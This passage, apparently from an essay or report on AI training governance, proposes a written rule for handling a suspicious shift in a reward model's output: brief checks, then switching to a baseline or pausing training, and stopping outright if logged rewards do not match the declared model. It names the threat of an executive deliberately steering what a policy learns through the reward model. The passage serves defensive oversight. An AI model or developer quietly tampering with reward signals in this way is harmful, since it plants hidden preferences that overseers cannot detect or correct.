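A sensible rule would let training continue during the first two checks, which take only minutes. If the shift remains after both and the log doesn't explain it, the developer switches to the baseline or pauses training, and releases nothing trained on the suspect model until it has the retraining results. The developer should stop training immediately if the logged rewards don't match the declared model, because nobody knows what the policy is learning from. The developer should write this rule down before the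 first audit and give the decision to someone outside the reward model team, or to the board if executives might be involved. Otherwise an executive who wants the preference to reach the policy can keep training going by asking for more checks.
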